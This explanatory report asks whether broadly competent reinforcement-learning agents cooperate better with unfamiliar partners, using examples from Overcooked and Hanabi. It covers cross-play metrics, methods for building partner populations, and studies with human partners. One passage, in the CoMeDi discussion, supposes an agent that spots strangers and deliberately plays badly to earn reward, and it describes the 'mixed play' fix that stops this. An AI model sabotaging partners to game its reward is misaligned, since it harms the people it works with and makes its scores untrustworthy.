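# Does general competence in reinforcement-learning agents predict cooperation with unfamiliar partners?

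## What do general competence and zero-shot cooperation mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase its total reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that determines how it acts on what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) classifies settings with several agents by their rewards. A setting is cooperative if all the agents receive the same reward, competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss, and mixed-motive if each agent has its own reward and their interests only partly overlap. The question here concerns the cooperative setting, where agents have no reason to exploit each other but can still fail badly together if each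 has learned a different way of doing the task.

Such failures are common. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a cooking game with copies of themselves. The agents scored very well with those copies and far worse with a model of human play. The usual remedy is to simulate a varied set of partners and train the agent against all of them. This takes a lot of resources because each new task needs a new set of partners, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Most of the field's work has still focused on it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on unfamiliar partners in the cooking game, almost all of them about covering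 the range of possible partners. Their example of what this work leaves out is a household robot, which would have to help unfamiliar people in unfamiliar homes.

An agent that learns to handle many environments may, as a by-product, become better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might need more general ways of coordinating than one that knows a single kitchen. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark that gives an agent a new partner and a new kitchen at once. If general competence does improve cooperation, builders can focus on varying the environments and would not have to simulate every kind of partner. Otherwise, an agent could pass every test of general competence and still fail to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

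### Scoring a pair of agents

The formal setting needs one main quantity. Let *c* be the agent under test, *p* its partner and *m* the level, meaning one specific instance of the environment, such as one kitchen layout. The return is the total reward that the team collects in one episode, that is, one game from start to finish. The expected return of the pair is then

S(c, p, m) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

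where sₜ is the state of the game at time step t, aₜ is the action of agent *c*, bₜ is the action of its partner, and R is the reward they share. The sum runs to the end of the episode. E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, including the starting state and any randomness in the two policies. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use a definition of this form.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play means testing it with partners from separate training runs. To measure both, researchers usually run one training method N times with different random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's chance events, such as the initial weights of the network.) They then pair every resulting agent with every other and enter the returns in an N × N table. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026),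 in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formulas. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal of that table, and the cross-play score is the average of everything off the diagonal:

SP(m) = (1/N) · Σᵢ S(i, i, m)

XP(m) = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ S(i, j, m)

The self-play to cross-play gap is SP − XP. A large gap means the agents do much worse with strangers than with their training partners. A small gap indicates good cooperation only if the scores are high, because agents that score zero with every partner also have a gap of zero. Wolski and colleagues therefore discard agents that score too low in self-play before comparing anything else.

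Researchers would like to have several teams each write the training program from scratch, but they usually train one program with different random seeds because that is easier. To test this substitute, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of one method by varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. They trained eight seeds of each and kept the 11 versions that produced competent agents. Pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports using seeds as a substitute, though only for one game and one training method.

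### Which strangers?

"Unfamiliar partner" has two meanings in this literature, and an agent that is ideal under one can be useless under the other.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. In its setting, independent designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, can agree on a learning method but not on the behaviour it will produce. Each designer trains agents alone. The agents then meet once, with no earlier games to observe and no time to adjust their policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a tighter version, in which the designers may share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code.

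Ad hoc teamwork is an older and more demanding problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) sets the challenge of building an agent that can work with previously unknown teammates, whoever programmed them. It proposes a test that compares two candidate agents. The examiner samples a task, draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random and lets each candidate in turn take that member's place. The candidate with the higher total score over many repetitions is the better teammate. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind such work: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and the whole team shares an objective, even if some teammates also have aims of their own.

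Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they both earn its value; otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point with their training partners. Two such agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 points on average. Hu and colleagues designed a training method called Other-Play for strict zero-shot coordination. Agents trained with it choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that strangers can single out, and they earn 0.9 every time with partners trained the same way.

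That agent earns nothing with partners from ordinary self-play, because none of them ever pulls the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an agent trained for ad hoc teamwork with those partners would choose at random among the other nine levers, for an expected reward of 0.11. So a claim that an agent "cooperates well with strangers" is incomplete without a description of those strangers.

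Researchers disagree on how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, whereas Hu and colleagues present the two as related but separate problems. Newer work often reports both kinds of test, but the terms vary. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses "cross-play" for partners from the same method and "held-out cross-play" for partners from other methods. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls the latter "inter-algorithm cross-play". This report uses "zero-shot cooperation" to mean working with any unfamiliar partner without prior joint training.

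### What counts as competence?

The word "competence" also has more than one meaning. Often it means skill on a single level with a familiar partner, which is S(c, c, m) on a level from training. Most headline scores in cooperative games measure this. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warned that a policy with a high self-play score is of little use if teammates must follow it exactly. The section "Does skill at one game make an agent a better partner?" looks at how far such skill carries over.

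Competence can also mean performance on held-out levels, which researchers keep out of training. The natural measure is the average of S(c, c, m) over those levels. The partner is still a copy, so only the level is new, and the score reflects generality separately from the effect of a new partner. Studies do not always measure this directly. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee et al., 2021) uses the number of unique training levels to represent the diversity of the environment. That number describes the agent's training, which may not match what the agent can do. The sections "Where does the claim that generality helps come from?" and "Does training on many levels help with new partners?" deal with competence in this sense.

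In its broadest sense, general competence is the range of different tasks that an agent has mastered. This differs from performance on held-out levels, because Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues define levels as having the same rules, actions and rewards, and differing only in how they start. An agent that can work in any kitchen has therefore still learned only one task. Agents built on language models come closest to mastering many tasks, and "Do language-model agents cooperate better with strangers?" covers them.

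In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) find similarly loose usage across the wider field, where "generalisation" may refer to new tasks, new layouts or new configurations of agents. They note that a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail when its partner follows a different convention, meaning an arbitrary but workable way of coordinating. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the cases with a two-by-two grid in which the partner and the environment can each be familiar or new. Generality concerns performance in a new environment with a familiar partner, while cooperation with strangers concerns performance with a new partner.

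The claim is that agents that do well in new environments should also do well with new partners. Any sample that mixes incompetent and capable agents will trivially show this correlation, because an agent that cannot carry an onion to a pot will score badly in all four cells of the grid. It is more worthwhile to test whether, among agents that already play well with their own copies, those that do better in new environments also lose less of their score when an unfamiliar partner replaces the copy.

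### The kitchens of Overcooked and the cards of Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a simplified research version of a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Under Carroll and colleagues' rules, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both players see the whole kitchen, and at every step each can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example by putting an onion on a counter. Carroll and colleagues scored episodes of 400 steps.

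Five levels have become standard. The table follows Carroll and colleagues' descriptions of them. Its scores come from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which trained ten agents on each level in ordinary self-play and then paired them with one another.

| Level | What it demands of two players | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way in a small shared space | 259 | 257 | 2 |
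| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each player does what its side of the kitchen favours | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling round a narrow loop without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing over ingredients, since neither player can make and serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter instead of carrying them all the way round | 163 | 59 | 104 |

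On two of the five levels, then, having an unfamiliar partner hardly affects the score. On Counter Circuit, it cuts the same kind of agent from about eight soups an episode to about three. The levels that separate good partners from bad ones are those that offer several workable routines. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with new partners, similarly notes that kitchens with more spare counters offer more ways to arrange a handover. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the weaker player limits the team's score on Forced Coordination. A poor result there may therefore reflect a poor partner rather than a poor match between the players.

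Hanabi, the other main test, is a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. Bard and colleagues describe a deck of 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, from which the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. A hint uses one of eight information tokens, and a discard recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero; otherwise the team earns a point for every card in its stacks, up to 25. Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full, so good teams use them to convey more than their literal content. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that a teammate's newest card was playable. The code works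 well between those agents, but no human partner would immediately understand it.

### Ten agents in a corridor

A made-up example shows why a skilled agent can fail to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. Two agents walk towards each other down a corridor. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise they collide and the team scores 0. Ten agents have trained separately in self-play. Five always keep left and five always keep right.

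Every agent scores 1 with a copy of itself, so the self-play score is a perfect 1. For cross-play, pick any agent and then draw a partner from the other nine. Four of the nine pass on the same side and five do not. The cross-play score is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the gap is 5/9. Treutlein and colleagues describe nearly the same case, with robots that learn at random to swerve left or right and so crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs. (Half is the limit that 4/9 approaches as an evenly split group grows.)

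More training in self-play would change nothing, because each agent already earns the maximum reward and can't gain by switching sides. The self-play score also doesn't depend on how many agents pass on each side. If nine agents passed on the left and one on the right, the self-play score would still be 1, while the cross-play score would rise to 0.8.

Suppose an eleventh agent always slows down and lets its partner choose. This avoids every collision but takes longer, so the team scores 0.8. The agent ranks last of the eleven in self-play, but it also scores 0.8 with any of the original ten, which average 0.44 when paired with one another.

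No pair actually scores the average of 4/9, since every pair scores either 1 or 0. Something similar happens in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues report a cross-play mean of 96 on Coordination Ring, with a standard deviation of 72, and on Counter Circuit most pairs of strangers do poorly or fail completely. Coordination Ring also has a problem much like the one in the corridor. Carroll and colleagues noticed that, for any given part of the job, their self-play agents usually worked with either clockwise or anticlockwise traffic but not both, and kept colliding with human players until the human gave way. However, Gessler and colleagues attribute much of the Overcooked gap to agents reaching states they never met in training, so clashing habits are not the only possible cause.

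The ten agents can also generalize to new corridors without getting better at cooperating with each other. In corridors they have never seen, whether wider, longer or bent, each can keep passing on its usual side. They then score perfectly in self-play on these held-out levels, but still only 4/9 in cross-play. Training on varied corridors could help only if an agent could no longer succeed by always passing on the same side, and even that might not be enough. If some corridors were blocked on the left and others on the right, training could produce one agent that goes left unless the left is blocked and another that goes right unless the right is blocked. Those two would collide in every open corridor. Training could also produce agents that watch where the other is heading and adjust. Because both kinds of agent can score perfectly in self-play, distinguishing them requires a test with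 unfamiliar partners.

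## How are partner populations built for testing?

The result of a zero-shot cooperation test depends on where the unfamiliar partners come from. Researchers developed most of the methods below to make training partners. They build a population of partners, freeze its policies and train one new agent to maximize its average return across the population. The same methods can supply test partners, as long as the agent being tested has never trained with those partners.

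### Seeds and checkpoints

The easiest population to build consists of the finished policies from separate seeds of one self-play program, which researchers already use for cross-play. But nothing in this method encourages the runs to differ. In the corridor example, nine out of ten runs might settle on passing on the left, and the population would barely test whether an agent can pass on the right.

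Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, added weaker partners to such a population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains pairs of agents in self-play from different seeds. It saves three versions from each run: the untrained network, which acts at random; a version from the middle of training, which earns about half the final return; and the finished policy. Twelve runs give 36 partners, and a new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this set. The new agent needs some memory of the current episode because it can only learn what its partner is like by watching. In their experiments, agents trained this way scored higher with both unfamiliar agents and people than agents trained in self-play or with an imitation of human players.

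Checkpoints add a range of skill but few new conventions, since a half-trained policy is usually a clumsy version of the finished one. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show the consequence in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen where a valid soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more moves, and every policy in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook onion soup. The agent trained with this population ignored a human partner who was collecting tomatoes. It added onions to the same pot, making the soup worthless.

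### Rewarding agents for being different

Other methods pay the agents in a population to differ. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) introduced a method that trains all n partners at once and adds a bonus to each one's reward. Let πᵢ(a | s) be the probability that agent i takes action a in state s. The method averages these probabilities over the population and rewards actions that are rare in it:

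π̄(a | s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − α · log π̄(a | s)

r is the game's own reward, and α sets the size of the bonus. Averaged over the population, the bonus equals α times the entropy of π̄, which measures how evenly the population spreads its choices.

Suppose the population has two agents in the corridor. If both always go left, π̄(left) is 1 and the bonus is zero. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, π̄ is 0.5 for each side and each agent earns a bonus of 0.69α. But two identical agents that each pick a side at random with equal probability also earn 0.69α, because random behaviour raises the entropy just as much as different fixed choices do.

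Jensen-Shannon divergence corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies:

JSD = H(π̄) − (1/n) · Σᵢ H(πᵢ)

where H stands for entropy. The left-goer and the right-goer have a divergence of 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, and the coin-tossers have 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. TrajeDi, a method that Lupu and colleagues published in 2021, maximises this divergence over whole trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions that make up an episode. The measure ignores whether a difference matters to a partner. Two agents with fixed routines that differ by one wasted step have the full divergence of 0.69, and so do two agents whose routines clash completely. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, make the same complaint with the example of two chefs who walk different routes through the kitchen while both doing nothing but carry onions.

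McKee and colleagues proposed a simpler measure called expected action variation, which is roughly the chance, from 0 to 1, that two agents drawn from the population would act differently in the same state. Because it averages over states, it can hide an important difference in a single state. For example, the ten corridor agents might act alike in 19 states and differ only in the twentieth, when they meet someone. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 choose opposite sides, so the variation is 25/45 in that state but only about 0.03 averaged over all 20. Ten agents that all keep left when they meet someone but move differently in the other 19 states would score far higher, even though they would never collide.

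CoMeDi, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats partners as different if they score badly together. It adds partners to the population one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the partners already there. An agent could meet this goal by recognising when it is playing with a stranger and deliberately playing badly. According to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), CoMeDi prevents this with "mixed play". The agent has to take over situations that arose partly in play with strangers and finish them well with its own copy, so sabotage would lower its reward.

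### Partners with other aims

All of these partners are still trained to score as many points as possible, whereas a person may have other preferences, such as a dislike of onions. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, a method from Yu and colleagues, therefore gives each partner its own hidden reward. The researcher lists events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draws a random weight for each. These weights define one partner's reward, and that partner trains alongside an agent that pursues the ordinary game reward. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes learns to fetch them even where onions would score more points. After many draws, the method compares how often each policy triggers each event and discards near-duplicates.

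Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward that would make it a sensible choice, so hidden rewards can in theory produce any partner that does not adapt. In practice, the method can only produce preferences that can be defined using the events the researcher has listed.

PopGen starts from descriptions in ordinary language. A large language model uses an account of the game to describe many more kinds of player than the researcher needs, such as one who specialises in taking onions to the pot. It then selects the best descriptions and turns each into a short Python program that plays the game. A second model that can interpret images examines recordings of the program playing from several starting positions and judges whether its play fits the description. If too few recordings fit, another model suggests corrections and the cycle repeats.

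Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with PopGen partners and tested them with scripted partners that they had specified without a language model. In Overcooked, the agents' average return with their worst test partner was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi's agents, 2.3 for those from Maximum Entropy Population training, and 0 for those from Fictitious Co-Play. PopGen's return varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so some results were very poor. Fictitious Co-Play failed because nearly all of its training partners fetched onions, and the agents that trained with them never put an onion in a pot when they played with the test partners.

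Every agent trained with only one or two distinct partners failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more training partners, the return with the worst test partner rose, to an average of 39 at best. The programs matched their descriptions in only 66% of recordings, averaged over four games.

### Imitations of people, and people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked and trained a network to predict what a person would do in each state, a technique called behaviour cloning. Other researchers can reuse the resulting model as a test partner. But behaviour cloning needs human data, and *ZSC-Eval* cautions that such models do not fully reproduce how people play. To make better use of limited data, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* trains a generative model on simulated players, adjusts it with a small amount of human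 play and then samples new partners from it.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build artificial partners that copy human limits instead of human behaviour. In their game, two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Each artificial partner perceives changes after a delay of about 80 to 110 milliseconds, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key and must then pause before its next action. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. These limits vary from partner to partner.

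To check how closely the constrained agents resembled people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play alone and compared 22 features of their play with the agents' play. On a statistical measure of distance, the constrained agents were 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The constraints therefore make the agents more like people, but still easy to distinguish from them.

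People are the most relevant test partners for an agent meant to work with people, but they are expensive, they learn as they play, and another laboratory cannot rerun an experiment with the same people. Many studies therefore combine several kinds of partner. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), for example, uses self-play agents, a behaviour-cloned model and people. Researchers who train agents across many kitchens have also run human studies (see "Does training on many levels help with new partners?" and "Does generality remove the need for varied training partners?").

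### How ZSC-Eval chooses and scores test partners

Most of these methods leave the tester with two problems. A population may contain twenty versions of one behavior and only one example of another, and weak partners can lower the score, as on Forced Coordination. *ZSC-Eval* addresses both problems with a three-step procedure.

It first generates candidates with what it calls behaviour-preferring rewards, which resemble the hidden rewards of Yu and colleagues:

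r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

Here φ records which events occur, and w holds a randomly drawn weight for each event. Limits on the size and number of the weights rule out very strange partners. The sum includes the game's own reward r so that a partner has no incentive to sabotage the team. Each candidate partner trains alongside a teammate that receives only r. By the end of training, the teammate is approximately the candidate's best response, the policy that earns the highest return when paired with that candidate.

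The toolkit then selects candidates whose best responses differ. It counts how often each event happens when best response i plays with its partner, writes the counts as a vector θᵢ and computes

diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

The determinant is zero if any two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they spread apart. Suppose one partner carries onions round the left of the kitchen and another round the right. Both need a teammate who delivers soup, so if the counts, suitably scaled, are (deliveries, onions), both best responses have the vector (1, 0) and the diversity is 0. If one partner is replaced with a player who only delivers, that player's best response is (0, 1) and the diversity rises to 1. Comparing the partners themselves could have made the two onion carriers count as different. The toolkit searches for the subset with the highest determinant and adds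 earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners. Even a best response earns only about half as much with these checkpoints.

The last step is the score, called best-response proximity. In the notation used earlier, with *c* for the agent and *p* for the partner, it is

BR-Prox(c, p) = S(c, p) / S(BR(p), p)

A score of 1 means the agent does as well as the partner's best response. The table shows the scores for two invented agents, each playing with one strong and one weak partner.

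| | With strong partner | With weak partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the best response | 200 | 60 | 130 |
| Return of agent A | 120 | 54 | 87 |
| Return of agent B | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Proximity of agent A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Proximity of agent B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

B has the higher average return, but A scores higher on proximity because it gets nearly all of the return possible with the weak partner, while B gets half. With a full population, the toolkit averages only the middle 50% of the scores so that a few extreme results do not dominate. Each score divides the agent's return by the return of a trained best response, so it comes out too high if training stopped short of the true best response.

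*ZSC-Eval* used this score to compare self-play with six methods for training cooperative agents. On the Overcooked levels Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods barely differed, and even self-play did well. The differences were larger on levels where the players share more of the kitchen or choose between recipes. They were also large in a football game with three players on the agent's side, where self-play scored 0.20 and the other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. In Overcooked, all the methods scored lower with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and adding training partners helped less with experts. One likely reason is that the training populations contain few distinct kinds of expert.

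### When a more diverse population does worse

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more diverse training population makes an agent more cooperative. They built a population with a quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions of as many different kinds as possible. The search divided behaviour into 1,000 cells according to how many onions and dishes the players picked up and how many ingredients they put in the pot. It then looked for the highest-scoring team for each cell.

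They compared this population with four others. For each population, they trained agents with the same learning method and three seeds, then tested them with partners from ZSC-Eval in six kitchens. The table gives averages over the kitchens. Spread of behaviour measures how widely the training partners' event counts vary, and cooperation is the normalised return with the test partners.

| Training population | Spread of skill | Spread of behaviour | Loss from partner swap | Cooperation |
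|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum Entropy Population training | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the most varied behaviour but produced the worst partners. Across all five populations, the rank correlation between spread of behaviour and cooperation was −0.4, but the sample is small, and without the quality-diversity population the correlation is 0.2. That population was also unusual in that it had by far the smallest spread of skill, and all its members began as copies of one trained agent, with the search changing only the last layer of the network. The result shows that varied behaviour is not enough to produce good partners, but it does not show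 that variety itself does harm.

Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that cooperation depends on whether the agent learns to respond to its partner. They measured this by swapping one training partner for another halfway through an episode. If the agent has adjusted to the original partner, the swap should lower the return. This loss had a rank correlation of 0.7 with cooperation. For agents from the quality-diversity population, the return rose slightly after a swap, which suggests that they played the same way with every partner.

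*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* found something similar in a small signalling game. As the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them increasingly settled on one compromise policy, while a system that identified its partner's type and switched to a specialist policy kept adapting.

The ranking in the table may also favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play, because ZSC-Eval makes its test partners in almost the same way as that method makes its training partners. To measure the effect of such a match, Simmons and colleagues tested four kinds of agent, each with new partners made by the method that had produced its training partners and then with partners made by the other three methods. Scores fell from 280.1 points to 232.6 for Fictitious Co-Play agents, and from 277.9 to 242.9 for agents from another population method. Scores rose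 from 203.4 to 266.6 for agents trained with the constrained partners, but mainly because those partners are the hardest for all the agents. With the same unfamiliar partners, these three kinds of agent did about equally well.

### Do artificial partners predict results with people?

*ZSC-Eval* provides the best direct evidence on scores. It ranked five training methods by how well their agents played with people, then by how well they played with artificial partners. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

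| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's selection | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour-cloned model of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

On Counter Circuit, self-play agents were almost useless as stand-ins for people, but testing with carefully chosen partners produced the same ranking of methods as testing with people. Five methods on two levels are too few to establish a general rule, and part of the ranking was easy to match because self-play came last with people on both levels.

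*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of Hanabi agents with scores the agents had earned without people. Each of the 241 participants played with two agents from a set of eight, without knowing which ones. After four games with an agent, they rated its teamwork, including how much they trusted it and how well they understood its intentions.

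Excluding an agent that played at random, people's ratings correlated at 0.17 with self-play scores and at 0.23 with cross-play scores among agents trained by the same method. The correlation with scores earned alongside agents from other methods was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. An agent trained with Other-Play scored highest with those other agents, averaging 16.4 points out of 25, but people rated it poorly. Obvious mistakes seem to have lowered the ratings. Participants could click a button when a move looked questionable, and 43% of the clicks that followed a played card concerned a card the agent should have known was unplayable.

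These figures use individual ratings, and people disagree about the same agent, so even a measure that ranked the agents perfectly would have a correlation well below 1. The ratings also measure liking rather than performance, and the score that a person and an agent reached together had a correlation of only 0.20 with the rating. The study is therefore good evidence against using cross-play to predict which agents people will prefer, but weaker evidence about how well people and agents will play together.

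Simmons and colleagues have designed a more direct test, which they had not yet run when they described it. A hundred people will each play 20 episodes of the landing game with each of four kinds of agent, in random order. They will also play alone, so that the analysis can account for their own ability. The study will use ten separately trained copies of each kind of agent, so that one lucky training run cannot decide the result. The researchers will then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as they did in cross-play. Three of the four kinds scored nearly the same in cross-play, so the clearest prediction to check is that the fourth, agents trained jointly with a single partner, will come last. A large difference among the other three would mean that cross-play doesn't measure something important to people.

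### What a test of generality needs

To test whether general competence improves cooperation, researchers must use test partners that differ from the training partners in more than their random seeds. The losses measured by Simmons and colleagues occurred even though every test partner was new to the agents, because the agents had become used to the method that generated their training partners as well as to the partners themselves. A comparison between a general agent and a narrow one would be unfair if the test partners were generated by the same method as only one agent's training partners.

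The partners should also vary in skill, up to the expert level, where current methods do worst. But if they differ only in skill, a highly competent agent can raise the team's score by doing most of the work itself, and competence will appear to predict cooperation even if the agent never adjusts to its partners. Best-response proximity reduces this problem by accounting for the score achievable with each partner, but it does not ensure that the partners follow different conventions.

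To test whether competence predicts cooperation, the population needs equally skilled partners that do the task in incompatible ways. One example is the signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In each of 16 rounds, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D. The other guesses the number, and the team gains a point if the guess is right and loses one if it is wrong. There are 24 ways to match four numbers with four letters, and a pair that agrees on any of them can earn the full 16 points. If two pairs use codes that differ only by swapping B and C, and they exchange partners without adapting, the new pairs will be right about half the time and earn about 0 points.

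The same paper gives a formula that can find such cases in other games. For two separately trained pairs, A and B, it divides the returns after an exchange of partners by the returns before it:

similarity(A, B) = [S(A₁, B₂) + S(B₁, A₂)] / [S(A₁, A₂) + S(B₁, B₂)]

The two pairs in the signalling game are equally skilled but have a similarity of about 0/32 = 0. A researcher could build a test population by keeping pairs with nearly equal self-play scores and low similarity to one another. To do well across that population, an agent would have to cope with conventions other than its own, because making up for weak partners would not be enough.

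## Does skill at one game make an agent a better partner?

In its narrowest form, the claim is that among agents that play the same game, those with higher self-play scores also score higher with unfamiliar partners. Most tests of this use Hanabi, where self-play agents were already scoring close to the maximum of 25 but failing with partners they had not trained with.

### Shuffling the colours

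Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play, the method that chooses the 0.9 lever, to address this problem. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, since renaming them throughout leaves the game unchanged, but two agents that train together can still give each colour a private meaning. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from a separate run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

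Other-Play makes such codes fail during training. Before each practice game, the program renames the colours at random, separately for each player. Suppose the first player uses "yellow" to mean "play your fifth card". Its partner sees the same hint under a randomly chosen name, which will be "yellow" only one time in five. The literal content of the hint survives, because the partner still sees which of its cards share a colour. In the notation used earlier, self-play maximises S(c, c, m), while Other-Play maximises

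E_φ[ S(c, φ(c), m) ]

where φ(c) is a copy of the agent that plays with renamed colours, and E_φ is the average over all 120 ways of renaming them.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. In some versions the agent also had to predict whether its own cards were playable, discardable or still unknown. They trained 12 agents per version, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and paired every agent with every other.

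| Version | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Self-play predicts so little here partly because all four versions score near the maximum, which leaves little room for variation. The prediction task trains an ordinary Hanabi skill, working out what one's own cards are. It raised cross-play by 15 points but self-play by only 0.12, so agents can have similar self-play scores and still differ in a skill that matters when they play with strangers.

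Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Under a rule that let teams keep their points after a third mistake, they averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so neither score predicted how badly it would do with people.

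### Rainbow agents and rule-based partners

Rainbow, a general-purpose learning method, looked like an exception. Bard and colleagues noticed that separate Rainbow runs tended to learn similar Hanabi strategies, but they gave no figures. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five Rainbow agents in self-play and confirmed this. Pairs from separate runs scored between 18.3 and 19.3, about the same as the agents scored with their own copies.

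The five Rainbow agents then played with seven simple rule-based programs, most of them modelled on human play. A typical program plays a card it can identify as safe. If there is none, it discards a card it can identify as useless, and failing that, it gives a hint. The best Rainbow agent averaged 4.67 points with these partners, while the programs averaged 10.39 with copies of themselves.

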